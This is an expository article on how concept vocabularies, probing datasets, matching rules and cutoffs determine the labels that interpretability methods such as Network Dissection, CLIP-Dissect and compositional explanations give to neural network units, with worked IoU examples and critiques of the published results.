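# How concept vocabularies and explainer models shape the labels given to neural network features

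## How a unit gets a label

Neural networks are computer programs that learn their behavior from examples. Between the input (a photograph, a sentence) and the output (a category, the next word), a network computes thousands or millions of intermediate numbers, which have no names. Anyone with access to the network can read these numbers, but knowing that the 412th number in some layer is 7.3 for a given photograph is uninformative until someone works out which other photographs increase it. Much of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work internally, consists of picking an internal number, collecting the inputs that make it large, and finding words to describe those inputs. Researchers have taken the words from fixed dictionaries of annotated pictures, their own word lists, paid annotators and, more recently, language models. Much of what they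 conclude about a network depends on which source they use.

A *unit* is any single internal variable of a network that researchers label. It can be a neuron, a feature of a sparse autoencoder (explained below), or a channel of a convolutional network (a filter that slides over an image and responds more or less strongly at each position). *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit more broadly, as any function that turns the network's input into one number. That number is the unit's *activation*, and a unit "fires" on an input when its activation is high. A channel produces a grid of numbers per image, so researchers often average the grid or take its maximum to get one activation.

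Oikarinen and colleagues treat a label as an approximation of this function in terms a person can follow, so someone who knows the label should be able to tell which inputs will make the unit fire. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) give a hypothetical example of how a wrong label can mislead. A network predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays, and its developers trace a prediction to a neuron they have labeled "lung opacity". The neuron actually responds to markings that one hospital puts on its films. A doctor who trusts the label would wrongly believe that the prediction has a medical basis. Some researchers expect less of their labels. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, attaches short labels to a few sparse autoencoder features to make its tables easier to follow, and warns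 that they are not definitive names.

### One concept or several

A unit is *monosemantic* if it responds to one concept and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a polysemantic neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), most neurons in modern transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) are polysemantic, although one layer can contain both kinds.

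*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes polysemantic neurons, which fire for unrelated features, from "multifaceted" ones, which fire for many types of feature that may well be related. The reader has to judge whether two features are related.

The usual explanation for why a network mixes features together is superposition. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons by storing them along overlapping directions, which works as long as few features are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks that shift to superposition as features become active less often. When each feature was active about half the time or more, every feature had its own neuron. At 15 percent, two neurons in five were still monosemantic, and at 12 percent only one was.

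Superposition isn't the only cause of polysemanticity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer with two neurons and two features, one feature per neuron. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both, but the features remain perfectly separate and can be recovered by rotating back. So a neuron can be polysemantic merely because the researcher looks along the neuron's axis while the features lie along other axes. According to the paper, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a full-size trained network.

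### Sparse autoencoders and CLIP

Polysemantic neurons are hard to name, so researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to replace them with units that are easier to name. An SAE is a second network that takes the activations *h* of one layer, rewrites them as a much longer list *z* in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds *h* from the remaining entries. In symbols, *z* = σ(*Uh* + *b*) and *ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*, where the function σ keeps strong entries and sets weak ones to zero. Training adjusts *U*, *D*, *b* and *c* to keep *ĥ* close to *h* while keeping *z* sparse. Each entry of *z* is an SAE feature, which researchers label as they would a neuron. Researchers also choose the length of *z*. Shi and colleagues list an SAE with 16 million entries for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million ever fire, and they stress that these widths are settings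 rather than counts of the model's features.

CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and texts, scores how well a text fits an image. As Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, researchers run CLIP on every image in a collection against every entry in a word list to get a table of how strongly each concept appears in each image. Before CLIP, people had to mark the concepts by hand. However, any mistake CLIP makes about an image carries over into the labels. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) takes the same approach to two very different kinds of unit, applying CLIP-type models to both channels of image classifiers and SAE features.

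### The four parts of a labeler

A *labeler* is the procedure that assigns words to a unit, and every labeler has four parts. The *vocabulary* is the set of words or descriptions it can output. This may be a closed dictionary or anything an explainer could write. An explainer is a language model that reads examples of a unit's activity and describes them. The *probing dataset* is the set of images or texts that researchers show the network to record when the unit is active. The *matching rule* is the formula that scores how well a word fits that activity. The *cutoff* is the score above which a unit counts as interpretable, or as a detector of some concept.

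Yan and colleagues write the first three parts as one line:

label = the concept *c* in *C* that maximizes sim(*f*, *c*; *D*)

Here *f* is the unit, *C* is the vocabulary, *D* is the probing dataset and sim is the matching rule. A concept is also a function that takes an image and returns the probability that the concept is present.

Some word in *C* always has the highest score, even for a unit whose activations are noise, so without a cutoff every unit gets a label. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) matched units to a dictionary of about 1,200 visual concepts and set the cutoff at a score of 0.04.

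Yan and colleagues also prove that, given enough images, the word this formula picks scores nearly as well as the best word in *C* would on all the images that *D* samples. A longer vocabulary weakens this guarantee only slightly. If the matching rule is plain accuracy (the share of images on which unit and concept agree), then with 10,000 images and 95 percent confidence, their bound puts every measured score within about 0.017 of the true one for a vocabulary of ten words and within about 0.023 for a thousand. But the guarantee only compares the chosen word with others in *C*, so more images won't help if the right concept is missing from the list. Their method for building sets of candidate labels that should contain the right concept with a known probability also assumes that this concept is in *C*.

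### A unit that fires on cats and dogs

In an invented example, a probing dataset holds 1,000 images: 50 of cats, 50 of dogs, 50 of rabbits and 850 of things that are not pets. One unit fires on exactly the cats and the dogs. The matching rule is *intersection over union* (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by the total area they cover. For whole images, this is the number of images where the unit fires and the word applies, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. IoU runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The cutoff is 0.4.

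| Vocabulary | Scores | Labels | How the unit looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog, car | cat 50/100 = 0.5; dog 50/100 = 0.5; car 0 | "cat", "dog" | polysemantic |
| pet, car, tree | pet 100/150 = 0.67; car 0; tree 0 | "pet" | monosemantic |
| car, tree | car 0; tree 0 | none | uninterpretable |

The network is the same in all three rows, and so are the images, the rule and the cutoff.

The other parts of the procedure can also change the label. With the vocabulary {pet, car, tree}, removing the rabbits from the probing dataset raises the score for "pet" to 100/100. Including 200 rabbits instead of 50 lowers it to 100/300, or 0.33, and the unit loses its label. With the vocabulary {cat, dog, car} and a dataset that contains no dogs, the unit looks like a perfect cat detector.

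If the cutoff rises to 0.6, "cat" and "dog" drop out and "pet" remains. At 0.7, "pet" drops out too. The result also depends on how many labels above the cutoff the researcher keeps. Bau and colleagues keep only the one with the highest score. If the unit misses a single dog, "cat" scores 0.505 and "dog" scores 0.49, so under this convention a unit that responds to both animals is listed as a cat unit.

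One matching rule scores a word by the share of the images on which the unit fires that the word covers. "Pet" then scores 1, but so does "photograph", which covers every image. Another rule uses the share of the word's images on which the unit fires, so "cat" and "dog" score 1 each and beat "pet" at 0.67. Oikarinen and colleagues, who call these rules recall and precision, found the same pattern in their own example and turned it into two tests. The first removes half of the images a correct label applies to, and the second adds as many wrong images as the label has right ones. A rule passes if the score drops in both tests. They tested 18 formulas on real units in vision and language models and on simulated units. The five that passed were correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. This is a reason to use IoU in the example, but the tests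 check only whether a rule detects labels that are too broad or too narrow, not which labels were available to choose from.

### The same effect in real networks

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran Bau and colleagues' labeler twice on the same scene-classification network, once with images from the ADE20k collection and once with images from Pascal. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels. Neuron 239 was labeled "pool-table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and neuron 257 went from "tent" to "bus". In other cases the label only became more or less specific, as with neuron 9, which was "plant" in one run and "potted-plant" in the other. Each collection has its own annotated concepts, so the vocabulary changed along with the images, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the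 images, since dogs, for instance, appear in 12 percent of Pascal and 0.5 percent of ADE20k.

Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether neuron 239 might simply be polysemantic, responding to both horses and pool tables, and found that the concept from the other collection usually scored below 0.04. That check is weaker than it looks, because IoU penalizes rare concepts. Suppose the invented dataset held 5 dogs instead of 50. The unit would still fire on every dog, but "dog" would score 5/55, about 0.09, against 0.91 for "cat". Similarly, a neuron that responds to both horses and something more common should score low for "horse" in a collection with few horses.

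Yan and colleagues compared two complete labeling methods on a single image classifier: the method of Bau and colleagues, and CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match units to a word list. They repeated each on 100 resampled versions of the probing dataset. The older method gave concrete labels that changed little between runs. CLIP-Dissect was less stable and leaned toward abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", though it sometimes caught a concept that the other method had missed, such as "birding" for neuron 89. Yan and colleagues suggest that the older method is steadier because it uses where in the image a unit fires. The two methods also draw on different vocabularies, however, which may explain some of the difference.

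### Three errors

The cat and dog unit shows three ways a vocabulary can fail. The simplest is a *missing word*. If the only labels available are "car" and "tree", the unit looks meaningless even if it responds consistently. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives a low score to a unit that matches a concept missing from their dictionary, however clear the concept is to a person. A count of "interpretable units" therefore includes only units that the supplied words can describe.

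A label can also be *too broad*. "Pet" gets the highest score in the table, but it implies that the unit fires on rabbits, which it never does. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the same problem with a unit labeled "bird" that fires only on flying birds. Such labels make a unit seem to match a familiar concept more closely than the evidence supports.

The vocabulary can also be too specific. If "cat" and "dog" each describe half of what a unit does, the unit seems to respond to two separate things. A researcher who keeps only one label leaves out the other half.

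A label that scores 1.0 doesn't show that a unit is monosemantic. If a unit fires on cats and dogs but not rabbits, the label "cat or dog" would score 1.0 in a vocabulary that allowed it, and so would a single word with that meaning. A label for a unit that fires on cats and suspension bridges could score 1.0 in the same way, but coining a word for that pair would hardly make the unit monosemantic in any useful sense. The score doesn't measure whether the things a unit fires on are related, as cats and dogs are, so someone has to judge that separately.

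Two questions apply to any labeler. The first is how far its words, and its rule for matching them, determine which units look monosemantic and which look mixed or meaningless. The second is how much of what researchers take a labeled unit to represent comes from the unit, and how much comes from the words available to them.

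## Network Dissection: matching units to a fixed dictionary

Before 2017, researchers who wanted to know what a unit in an image network responded to usually collected the image patches that activated it most and described what the patches had in common, or paid other people to do so. Network Dissection, by Bau and colleagues, computes the label instead. It uses images whose contents people have already outlined and named, finds where in those images a unit fires, and picks the name whose outlines overlap most with those places. Automatic labeling of units largely began with this method, and many later labelers keep its design but replace one part, often the vocabulary.

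Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) give an extended account of the same method in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They point out that people can't describe units fast enough for networks as large as those in the ResNet family of very deep image classifiers, which is a practical reason to automate the work. Both papers define interpretability as alignment with a set of human-interpretable concepts, so the results depend on which concepts are in the set.

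### The Broden dictionary

The set, Broden (short for "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset"), has about 60,000 images. Bau and colleagues built it from five existing collections of annotated images, which together cover scenes, objects, object parts, materials and textures. They added color labels with a program that gives every pixel one of eleven common color names.

| Category | Classes | Average images per class | What carries the label |
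|---|---|---|---|
| scene | 468 | 38 | the whole image |
| object | 584 | 491 | outlined pixels |
| part | 234 | 854 | outlined pixels |
| material | 32 | 1,703 | outlined pixels |
| texture | 47 | 140 | the whole image |
| color | 11 | 59,250 | every pixel |

The class counts add up to 1,376, but the papers give a total of 1,197. Neither paper explains the difference, but some words are probably counted in more than one category.

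The five collections used different names for the same things, so Bau and colleagues merged labels until every class corresponded to an English word. They joined synonyms, dropped positional words such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". They also dropped any label with fewer than 10 images. For example, a black pixel labeled "left front cat leg" in one of the original collections counts as "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden.

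Merging limits which labels the method can assign. For example, Broden has no label for a unit that fires only on the front legs of cats. The unit only partly matches "cat", because it misses most of each animal, and only partly matches "leg", because it misses the legs of everything else. The vocabulary also has far more objects (584) and parts (234) than textures (47) and colors (11). This matters most for the early layers of a network, which tend to respond to colors and textures.

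### From activations to a label

The labeler runs the network on every Broden image and records the unit's activation at each position in a grid that is much coarser than the image. In VGG-16, a standard image classifier, the last convolutional layers produce a 14-by-14 grid for a 224-by-224-pixel image, so each activation corresponds to a 16-by-16 block of pixels.

The labeler then sets an activation threshold *T* for the unit *k*, chosen so that the unit exceeds it at 0.5 percent of all positions in the whole dataset:

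P(*a*ₖ > *T*ₖ) = 0.005

Each unit gets its own threshold, set so that every unit fires on the same share of the dataset, however large its activations are and whether or not it responds to anything in particular.

Next, the labeler enlarges the grid to the size of the annotated image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between grid points with weighted averages of their neighbors. It keeps the positions at or above *T*ₖ. The result for an image *x* is a mask *M*ₖ(*x*), the region where the unit fires. For a concept *c*, Broden supplies a second mask, *L*_c(*x*), which covers the pixels with that label. The score is

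IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∩ *L*_c(*x*)| / Σ |*M*ₖ(*x*) ∪ *L*_c(*x*)|

where the bars count pixels and both sums run over images. The labeler adds up the overlaps for all the images before it divides, so the score is one number for the dataset and not an average of scores for single images. The sums include only images with at least one label in the same category as *c*, because the collections behind Broden don't all annotate the same things.

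Suppose the unit fires on 5,000 of the 1,000,000 pixels in the images counted. Dogs cover 20,000 pixels, and the two regions share 4,000. The IoU for "dog" is 4,000 / 21,000, or about 0.19, even though 80 percent of the pixels the unit fires on show dogs.

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the match scores above the 0.04 cutoff. To summarize a layer, Bau and colleagues count the distinct concepts that its units detect, which they call the number of *unique detectors*. Thirty units labeled "airplane" add one to this count. ResNet had more unique detectors than three older designs (VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet), and networks trained to recognize scenes had more than networks trained to recognize objects. According to the paper, a different cutoff changes the number of detectors but not the order of the networks.

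Some units respond to more than one concept. Bau and colleagues show a GoogLeNet unit that fires on horses and dogs, and another that fires on white ellipsoids and jets. They describe these units as responding to generalizations of concepts, but Network Dissection still labels each with a single word. Later researchers allowed labels that join Broden's words with AND, OR and NOT.

### Concepts too small or too large to detect

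The formula and the fixed 0.5 percent rule out some words whatever the network has learned. The overlap of two regions can't be larger than the smaller region, and their union can't be smaller than the larger one. IoU is therefore at most the smaller area divided by the larger. If the unit's mask covers 0.5 percent of the pixels and the concept covers *q* percent, then

IoU ≤ *q* / 0.5 when *q* is at most 0.5, and IoU ≤ 0.5 / *q* when *q* is larger.

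For the IoU to exceed 0.04, *q* must be between 0.02 percent (0.04 × 0.5) and 12.5 percent (0.5 / 0.04). Bau and colleagues don't state this range, but it follows from their formula if the mask covers 0.5 percent of the pixels in the images counted.

The same arithmetic shows how much of the unit's mask has to fall on a concept for the unit to get the label:

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the mask that must fall on the concept to reach 0.04 |
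|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 4%, covering the whole concept |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.025 | not possible |

So the cutoff of 0.04 is lenient for concepts that cover few pixels and very strict for concepts that cover many. A unit can count as a detector of a concept that covers 0.5 percent of the pixels even if 92 percent of the unit's mask falls outside the concept. If the concept covers 10 percent of the pixels, at most a fifth of the mask can fall outside it.

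Color words do badly under this rule. Broden gives every pixel one of eleven color names, so the average color covers about 9 percent of the pixels. A unit that fires only on one such color can reach an IoU of at most 0.055. An object that covers 0.5 percent of the pixels scores higher once about a tenth of the unit's mask falls on it. Because the labeler keeps only the top-scoring word, a pure color unit could easily be named after an object that often has that color.

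The range of detectable concept sizes also depends on the activation threshold. If units fire on 0.25 percent of positions, the detectable concepts cover between 0.01 and 6.25 percent of the pixels. If they fire on 4 percent, the range starts at 0.16 percent and has no upper limit. Zhou and colleagues tried thresholds between these two values. As this predicts, tighter thresholds identified fewer objects, and looser ones gave more units the names of colors, textures and large regions. They show one unit sensitive to paintings and another sensitive to horses, and at a loose threshold the best word for both is "brown". They prefer the tight threshold because it picks out what is specific to each unit. The label "horse" then describes only the unit's strongest responses, not everything it responds to.

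The sums cover only images with labels in the right category, which affects texture words in two ways. First, the upper limit no longer applies to them if a unit fires almost only on texture images. Broden has roughly 6,600 of these (47 classes of about 140), and such a unit's mask could cover around 4.5 percent of the pixels counted. Second, a unit's behavior on ordinary photographs doesn't count against a texture label. If a unit fires on chequered patterns and also on many things in street scenes, the street scenes don't affect its score for "chequered" because they have no texture labels.

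### How people judged the labels

Bau and colleagues compared their labels with human descriptions for one network, an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. Raters in an earlier study had written short phrases for its units, and Bau and colleagues counted a unit as interpretable if other raters accepted its phrase. They then showed raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, 15 images per unit with the most activating regions highlighted, and asked whether a given phrase described most of the regions. The raters didn't know whether a person or the labeler had produced the phrase. A second round of ratings for the human phrases gave a baseline. In the table, conv1 is the first convolutional layer and conv5 is the last.

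| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrases that raters accepted | Network Dissection labels that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The gap is widest in the first layer. Bau and colleagues attribute this to the vocabulary, saying that Broden's color and texture words are enough to describe only a minority of the units there. Zhou and colleagues' breakdown by concept type partly supports this explanation. For texture units in conv1, raters accepted 26 percent of the labels and 68 percent of the human phrases. Even in conv5, where the labeler does best overall, the figures for texture units are 39 and 96 percent. The gap in conv5 is much smaller for object units, at 75 against 90 percent, and for scene units the labeler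 scored slightly higher, 86 against 81 percent, though there were only 21 of them.

The poor labels for color units are harder to explain by missing words alone. In conv1, raters accepted 44 percent of the labels but 92 percent of the human phrases. Broden gives every pixel one of eleven color names, but these may be too few to describe what the units respond to. The matching rule may also contribute, because it puts common colors at a disadvantage against small objects.

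The percentages also exclude the many units for which people had found no acceptable phrase, so 37 percent in conv1 means about 21 of 96 units, and 71 percent in conv5 means about 138 of 256. The test therefore can't show how often the method assigns a confident label to a unit that people find meaningless. Because raters saw only the regions with the highest activations, a label could also pass even if the unit doesn't respond to most instances of the concept.

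Sometimes the labeler and the raters gave different but sensible answers. One unit in conv4 got the label "crosswalk", while a person had called it "horizontal lines". Another got "chequered" where the person had written "windows". Bau and colleagues treat these as different descriptions of the same visual concept, but the descriptions predict different behavior. A unit that responds to horizontal lines should also fire on window blinds and staircases, while one that responds to crosswalks should not. If most strong horizontal stripes in the image collection belong to crosswalks, the top images look the same either way, and the unit gets whichever label is in the dictionary. "Horizontal lines" was probably not available, since Broden's classes are English words with positional distinctions removed. For the second unit, the scoring rule may have favored "chequered", since windows in ordinary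 photographs don't reduce the score of a texture word.

### Rotating the units

Bau and colleagues also used their labeler to test whether single units are the right thing to label. Earlier work had concluded that random combinations of units looked just as meaningful as single units. If so, a neuron that matches "lamp" would not be unusual, because almost any mixture of neurons would also match some concept.

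Zhou and colleagues replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet with 256 mixtures of the same units. The layer's output *f*(*x*) becomes *Qf*(*x*), where *Q* is a random rotation. The rotation loses no information, since a network that undoes it before the next layer produces exactly the same outputs. To check that a network can also learn from the rotated version, they retrained the later layers of a scene classifier separately on the original and rotated units, and reached 51.9 and 51.7 percent accuracy, respectively.

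The rotated layer had 80 percent fewer unique detectors, and partial rotations produced smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on a scene-trained network and on an object-trained one. The number of detectors fell in both, but it fell further in the scene-trained network, which started with more. Bau and colleagues conclude that interpretability is a property of the particular axes the network has learned, and that researchers have to measure it separately from accuracy.

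Gaps in Broden can't by themselves explain a drop from the original units to the rotated ones. The rotated units might match concepts that Broden doesn't contain, but both sets are tested with the same dictionary, images and cutoff, so the gaps should affect both alike.

The reply holds if the gaps in the dictionary are random, but they may not be. English words might suit the original units better than the rotated ones for reasons unrelated to how consistent either set is. Zhou and colleagues provide a little evidence on this from comparing the best original unit for a concept with the best rotated one. The original usually looked better and scored higher. But for some concepts, such as heads, the rotated unit's top images looked highly consistent while its IoU over the whole dataset was low. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that top images can make a unit look better than it is. The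 rotated unit could also be responding consistently to something that "head" describes badly. Asking people to describe the rotated units in their own words would help distinguish these explanations.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, ran a better test of the objection. They repeated the rotation experiment, again with Broden, on three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object categories: a standard ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 without the ReLU that normally follows each block of layers, and ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no such function at that point. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Because it acts on each unit separately, it treats the units' own axes differently from mixtures of units, and Godfrey and colleagues prove a version of this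 mathematically.

Rotation lowered the share of interpretable units in the standard ResNet-50, left it level in the modified one and raised it in ConvNeXt. If Broden's words simply suited unrotated units, the share should have fallen in all three. The two networks without ReLU had less to lose because they started with far fewer interpretable units, but this doesn't explain the rise in ConvNeXt. The drop therefore seems to come mostly from how the network is built. The experiment supports the claim that, in networks with a ReLU at that point, single units match Broden's words better than random mixtures do. The mixtures could still be meaningful, since a low score against Broden can't show that a unit is meaningless.

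### Missing words and low scores

Bau and colleagues call IoU "an objective confidence score for interpretability" that researchers can compare across networks, but they concede that a unit scores low if Broden lacks its concept. Zhou and colleagues note that some missing concepts are hard to name, such as "the corner of a room", and that others are narrower than any word in Broden. For example, a unit that detects the legs of wooden stools gets a low score for "chair" and may not count as a detector. They add that the method misses concepts that several units represent together, and that masks may be off by a few pixels.

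These gaps weaken the comparisons between networks. The score is reproducible, but the ranking is fair only if Broden suits all the networks equally well. Bau and colleagues suggest that scene-trained networks have more detectors because a scene contains many objects. But much of Broden consists of annotated scenes, so its words may also fit what those networks learn. In another experiment, tripling the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units gave more unique detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few. The paper suggests that AlexNet had reached its capacity to separate concepts, or that the task needed no more of them. Broden may also have lacked words for whatever the extra units were doing.

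Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, finds the method's results unimpressive even for concepts that Broden includes. The best example units reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and Bau and colleagues don't explain their low cutoff of 0.04. Even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass the cutoff, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. Many concepts match several units, up to 37 for "airplane". Freiesleben also argues that a unit represents a concept only if the network uses the unit for that concept, and that overlap alone can't show this.

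Freiesleben is too harsh in taking an IoU of 0.3 to mean that the two regions match only to 30 percent. Two regions of equal size that share 46 percent of their area have an IoU of 0.3. Low scores also result partly from the thresholding rule, which keeps only the top 0.5 percent of a unit's activations. If a concept covers 2 percent of the pixels, the score can't exceed 0.25, even for a unit that fires only on that concept.

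His argument about the cutoff is stronger. If a unit and a concept each covered 0.5 percent of the pixels at random, their IoU would be about 0.0025. An IoU of 0.04 is about 16 times that, which is good evidence that the unit is related to the concept. But only about 8 percent of such a unit's mask falls on the concept, so calling it a "detector" is misleading.

The 37 units labeled airplane may be copies of one concept, or they may respond to different things for which Broden has only one label. Zhou and colleagues note that units with the same label in the same network can differ visibly in what activates them, which suggests that at least some of the repetition comes from the vocabulary.

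Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested some of the labels with a different matching rule. They took the units with the highest Network Dissection score for "bus" in three convolutional networks and ran them on ImageNet photographs, which include school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses. On average, bus images activated the units only modestly more than other images did. The researchers also measured the share of buses among the 60 images that activated each unit most. An earlier study had called a unit an object detector only if this share exceeded 75 percent. None of the three bus units reached that level, and for at least one the share was zero.

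This doesn't prove the "bus" labels wrong. Network Dissection tests whether a unit fires on the right part of an image, while Gale and colleagues tested whether it fires on the right images, using a different set of photographs. But someone who reads "bus detector" would expect the unit to pass both tests. Gale and colleagues say that how selective a unit must be to be called a detector is ultimately a question of terminology.

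### A model in place of the annotators

Image generators produce new pictures that have no human outlines, which made their units harder to label. *GAN Dissection* (2018) applied the same IoU rule to generators, using any concept for which it had a segmentation, a map of which pixels show the concept. In one layer of a generator of dining-room images, 31 of 512 units matched tables or parts of tables.

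Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, replaced Broden with a segmentation model, a separate network trained to mark objects, parts and materials in any photograph, and added color names as before. This let them test a scene classifier on validation photographs that nobody had outlined. They raised the share of positions on which a unit fires from 0.5 to 1 percent and kept the cutoff at 0.04. By the earlier arithmetic, a concept is then detectable only if it covers about 0.04 to 25 percent of the pixels.

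The vocabulary grew to about 1,800 concepts: 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colors. It no longer included scenes or textures. Most of the parts are the top, bottom, left and right halves of objects, which Bau, Zhu and colleagues added even though the 2017 version had deliberately removed such positions from the dictionary. In the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained VGG-16, the new labeler found units for 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colors. With this vocabulary it could not label any unit as a texture or scene, whereas the 2017 labeler had produced both kinds of label in the last layer of AlexNet.

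The segmentation model also makes mistakes. Its average IoU against human outlines is 23.4 percent for objects, 28.8 percent for parts and 54.2 percent for materials. Because the labeler compares units with the model's outlines, a unit that matched the human outlines of objects perfectly would score only about 0.23 on average. Some low scores may therefore reflect the segmentation model's errors rather than a poor match between unit and word.

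Unit 150 in the VGG-16 network got the label "airplane" with an IoU of 9 percent. Bau and colleagues tested it on ImageNet by checking whether its highest activation in an image exceeded a fixed value. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of airplane images above the value and the share of other images below it, was 85.6 percent. This figure makes the unit look more different from the bus units than it is, because airplanes make up only 2 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. If the unit is right 85.6 percent of the time on both kinds of image, then among 1,000 images, one from each category, it fires on about 2 airplanes and about 144 other things. Gale and colleagues found the same problem in AlexNet. The unit that best separated monarch butterflies from other images scored very well on a similar measure, but more than 99 percent of the images above its best threshold showed something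 else.

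## Compositional explanations: joining dictionary words with AND, OR and NOT

Network Dissection gives each unit one word, so it has no accurate label for a unit that fires on both horses and dogs. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps its annotated images, activation threshold and IoU rule, but allows labels that combine several words from the Broden dictionary. For example, the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" covers every pixel labeled "water" or "river", except those also labeled "blue". The labeler computes this region from the three words' masks and compares it with the region where the unit fires, as it would for a single word.

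Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier. Their vocabulary had 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colors.

### How the search builds a formula

Trying every formula would take too long. With 1,105 words and three ways to attach a new one (OR, AND, AND NOT), there are about 12 billion three-word formulas, counting different orders separately. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search. The labeler scores each word on its own and keeps the ten best. It then attaches other words to each of the ten, scores the results, and again keeps the ten best. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum number of words, and the highest-scoring formula becomes the label.

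With formulas of length 1, the method is the same as Network Dissection, and the average IoU over all units was 0.059. At length 10 it was 0.099, or 68 percent higher, and longer formulas added little.

Longer formulas fit unit 106 better. Its best single word was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, while the best three-word formula scored 0.12 and the best ten-word formula scored 0.17. The ten-word formula includes bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, batter's boxes, baseball stadiums, baseball fields, tennis courts and badminton courts, and excludes football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit detects sports fields in general, apart from football fields. No single word in the dictionary fit the unit well, so the formula listed examples instead.

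Part of the rise in IoU comes from the scoring rule, though. Suppose a formula scores *s*, and the search adds a word with OR. The word brings *h* new pixels inside the region where the unit fires and *m* new pixels outside it. The overlap grows by *h* and the union grows by *m*, so the score rises whenever

*h* / *m* > *s*

At *s* = 0.059, this requires only about one in 18 of the new pixels to fall where the unit fires. A unit fires on 0.5 percent of pixels, so one in 18 is about 11 times the rate expected by chance, and a word that passes this test is probably related to the unit. But the score rises in the same way whether or not the new word is related to the words already in the formula.

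### One abstraction or several unrelated things

Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units, together with their ten-word formulas, to see whether units that respond to several dictionary words had learned one general concept or were polysemantic. They judged that 88 units (69 percent) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 40 (31 percent) were polysemantic.

In 50 of the 88 meaningful units, the words in the formula are clearly related, as with different kinds of tower. Another 10 units respond to a narrower version of a dictionary concept, such as water that isn't blue. For the remaining 28, the images look alike but the words don't seem to belong together. Mu and Andreas call one of these units, with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", a detector of vertical rails, which Broden doesn't annotate.

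Compare this with unit 21, whose three-word formula is "bookcase OR fire station OR book". Mu and Andreas call this unit polysemantic. The two formulas have the same logical form, and a high score doesn't settle the matter either, as a few units from the paper's appendix show:

| Unit | Best single word (IoU) | Best three-word formula (IoU) | How Mu and Andreas describe the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
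| 7 | vineyard (0.057) | vineyard OR orchard OR corn field (0.127) | fields of plants |
| 14 | boxing ring (0.038) | boxing ring OR corral OR indoor bleachers (0.061) | fences, horizontal lines |
| 32 | red (0.045) | fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring (0.058) | red things |
| 18 | badlands (0.047) | badlands OR needleleaf forest OR slot machine (0.072) | polysemantic: rocks, forests, other |
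| 21 | bookcase (0.063) | bookcase OR fire station OR book (0.098) | polysemantic: bookcases, fire stations |

The two polysemantic units score higher than the unit for red things. "Vertical rails" differs from "bookcases and fire stations" because a person looked at the pictures and saw a common property in the first case and none in the second. Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the disjunction problem.

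The 31 percent figure therefore depends on how good the reader is at spotting common properties. The ten-word formula for unit 21 also includes video stores and garage doors, and someone determined to find a single concept might suggest that these and bookcases all show rows of parallel strips. That could be right, or it could be a pattern people find in any collection of pictures if they look long enough. Mu and Andreas don't report how often a second person would have agreed with their judgments, so it's hard to say how much the 69/31 percent split would change with other readers.

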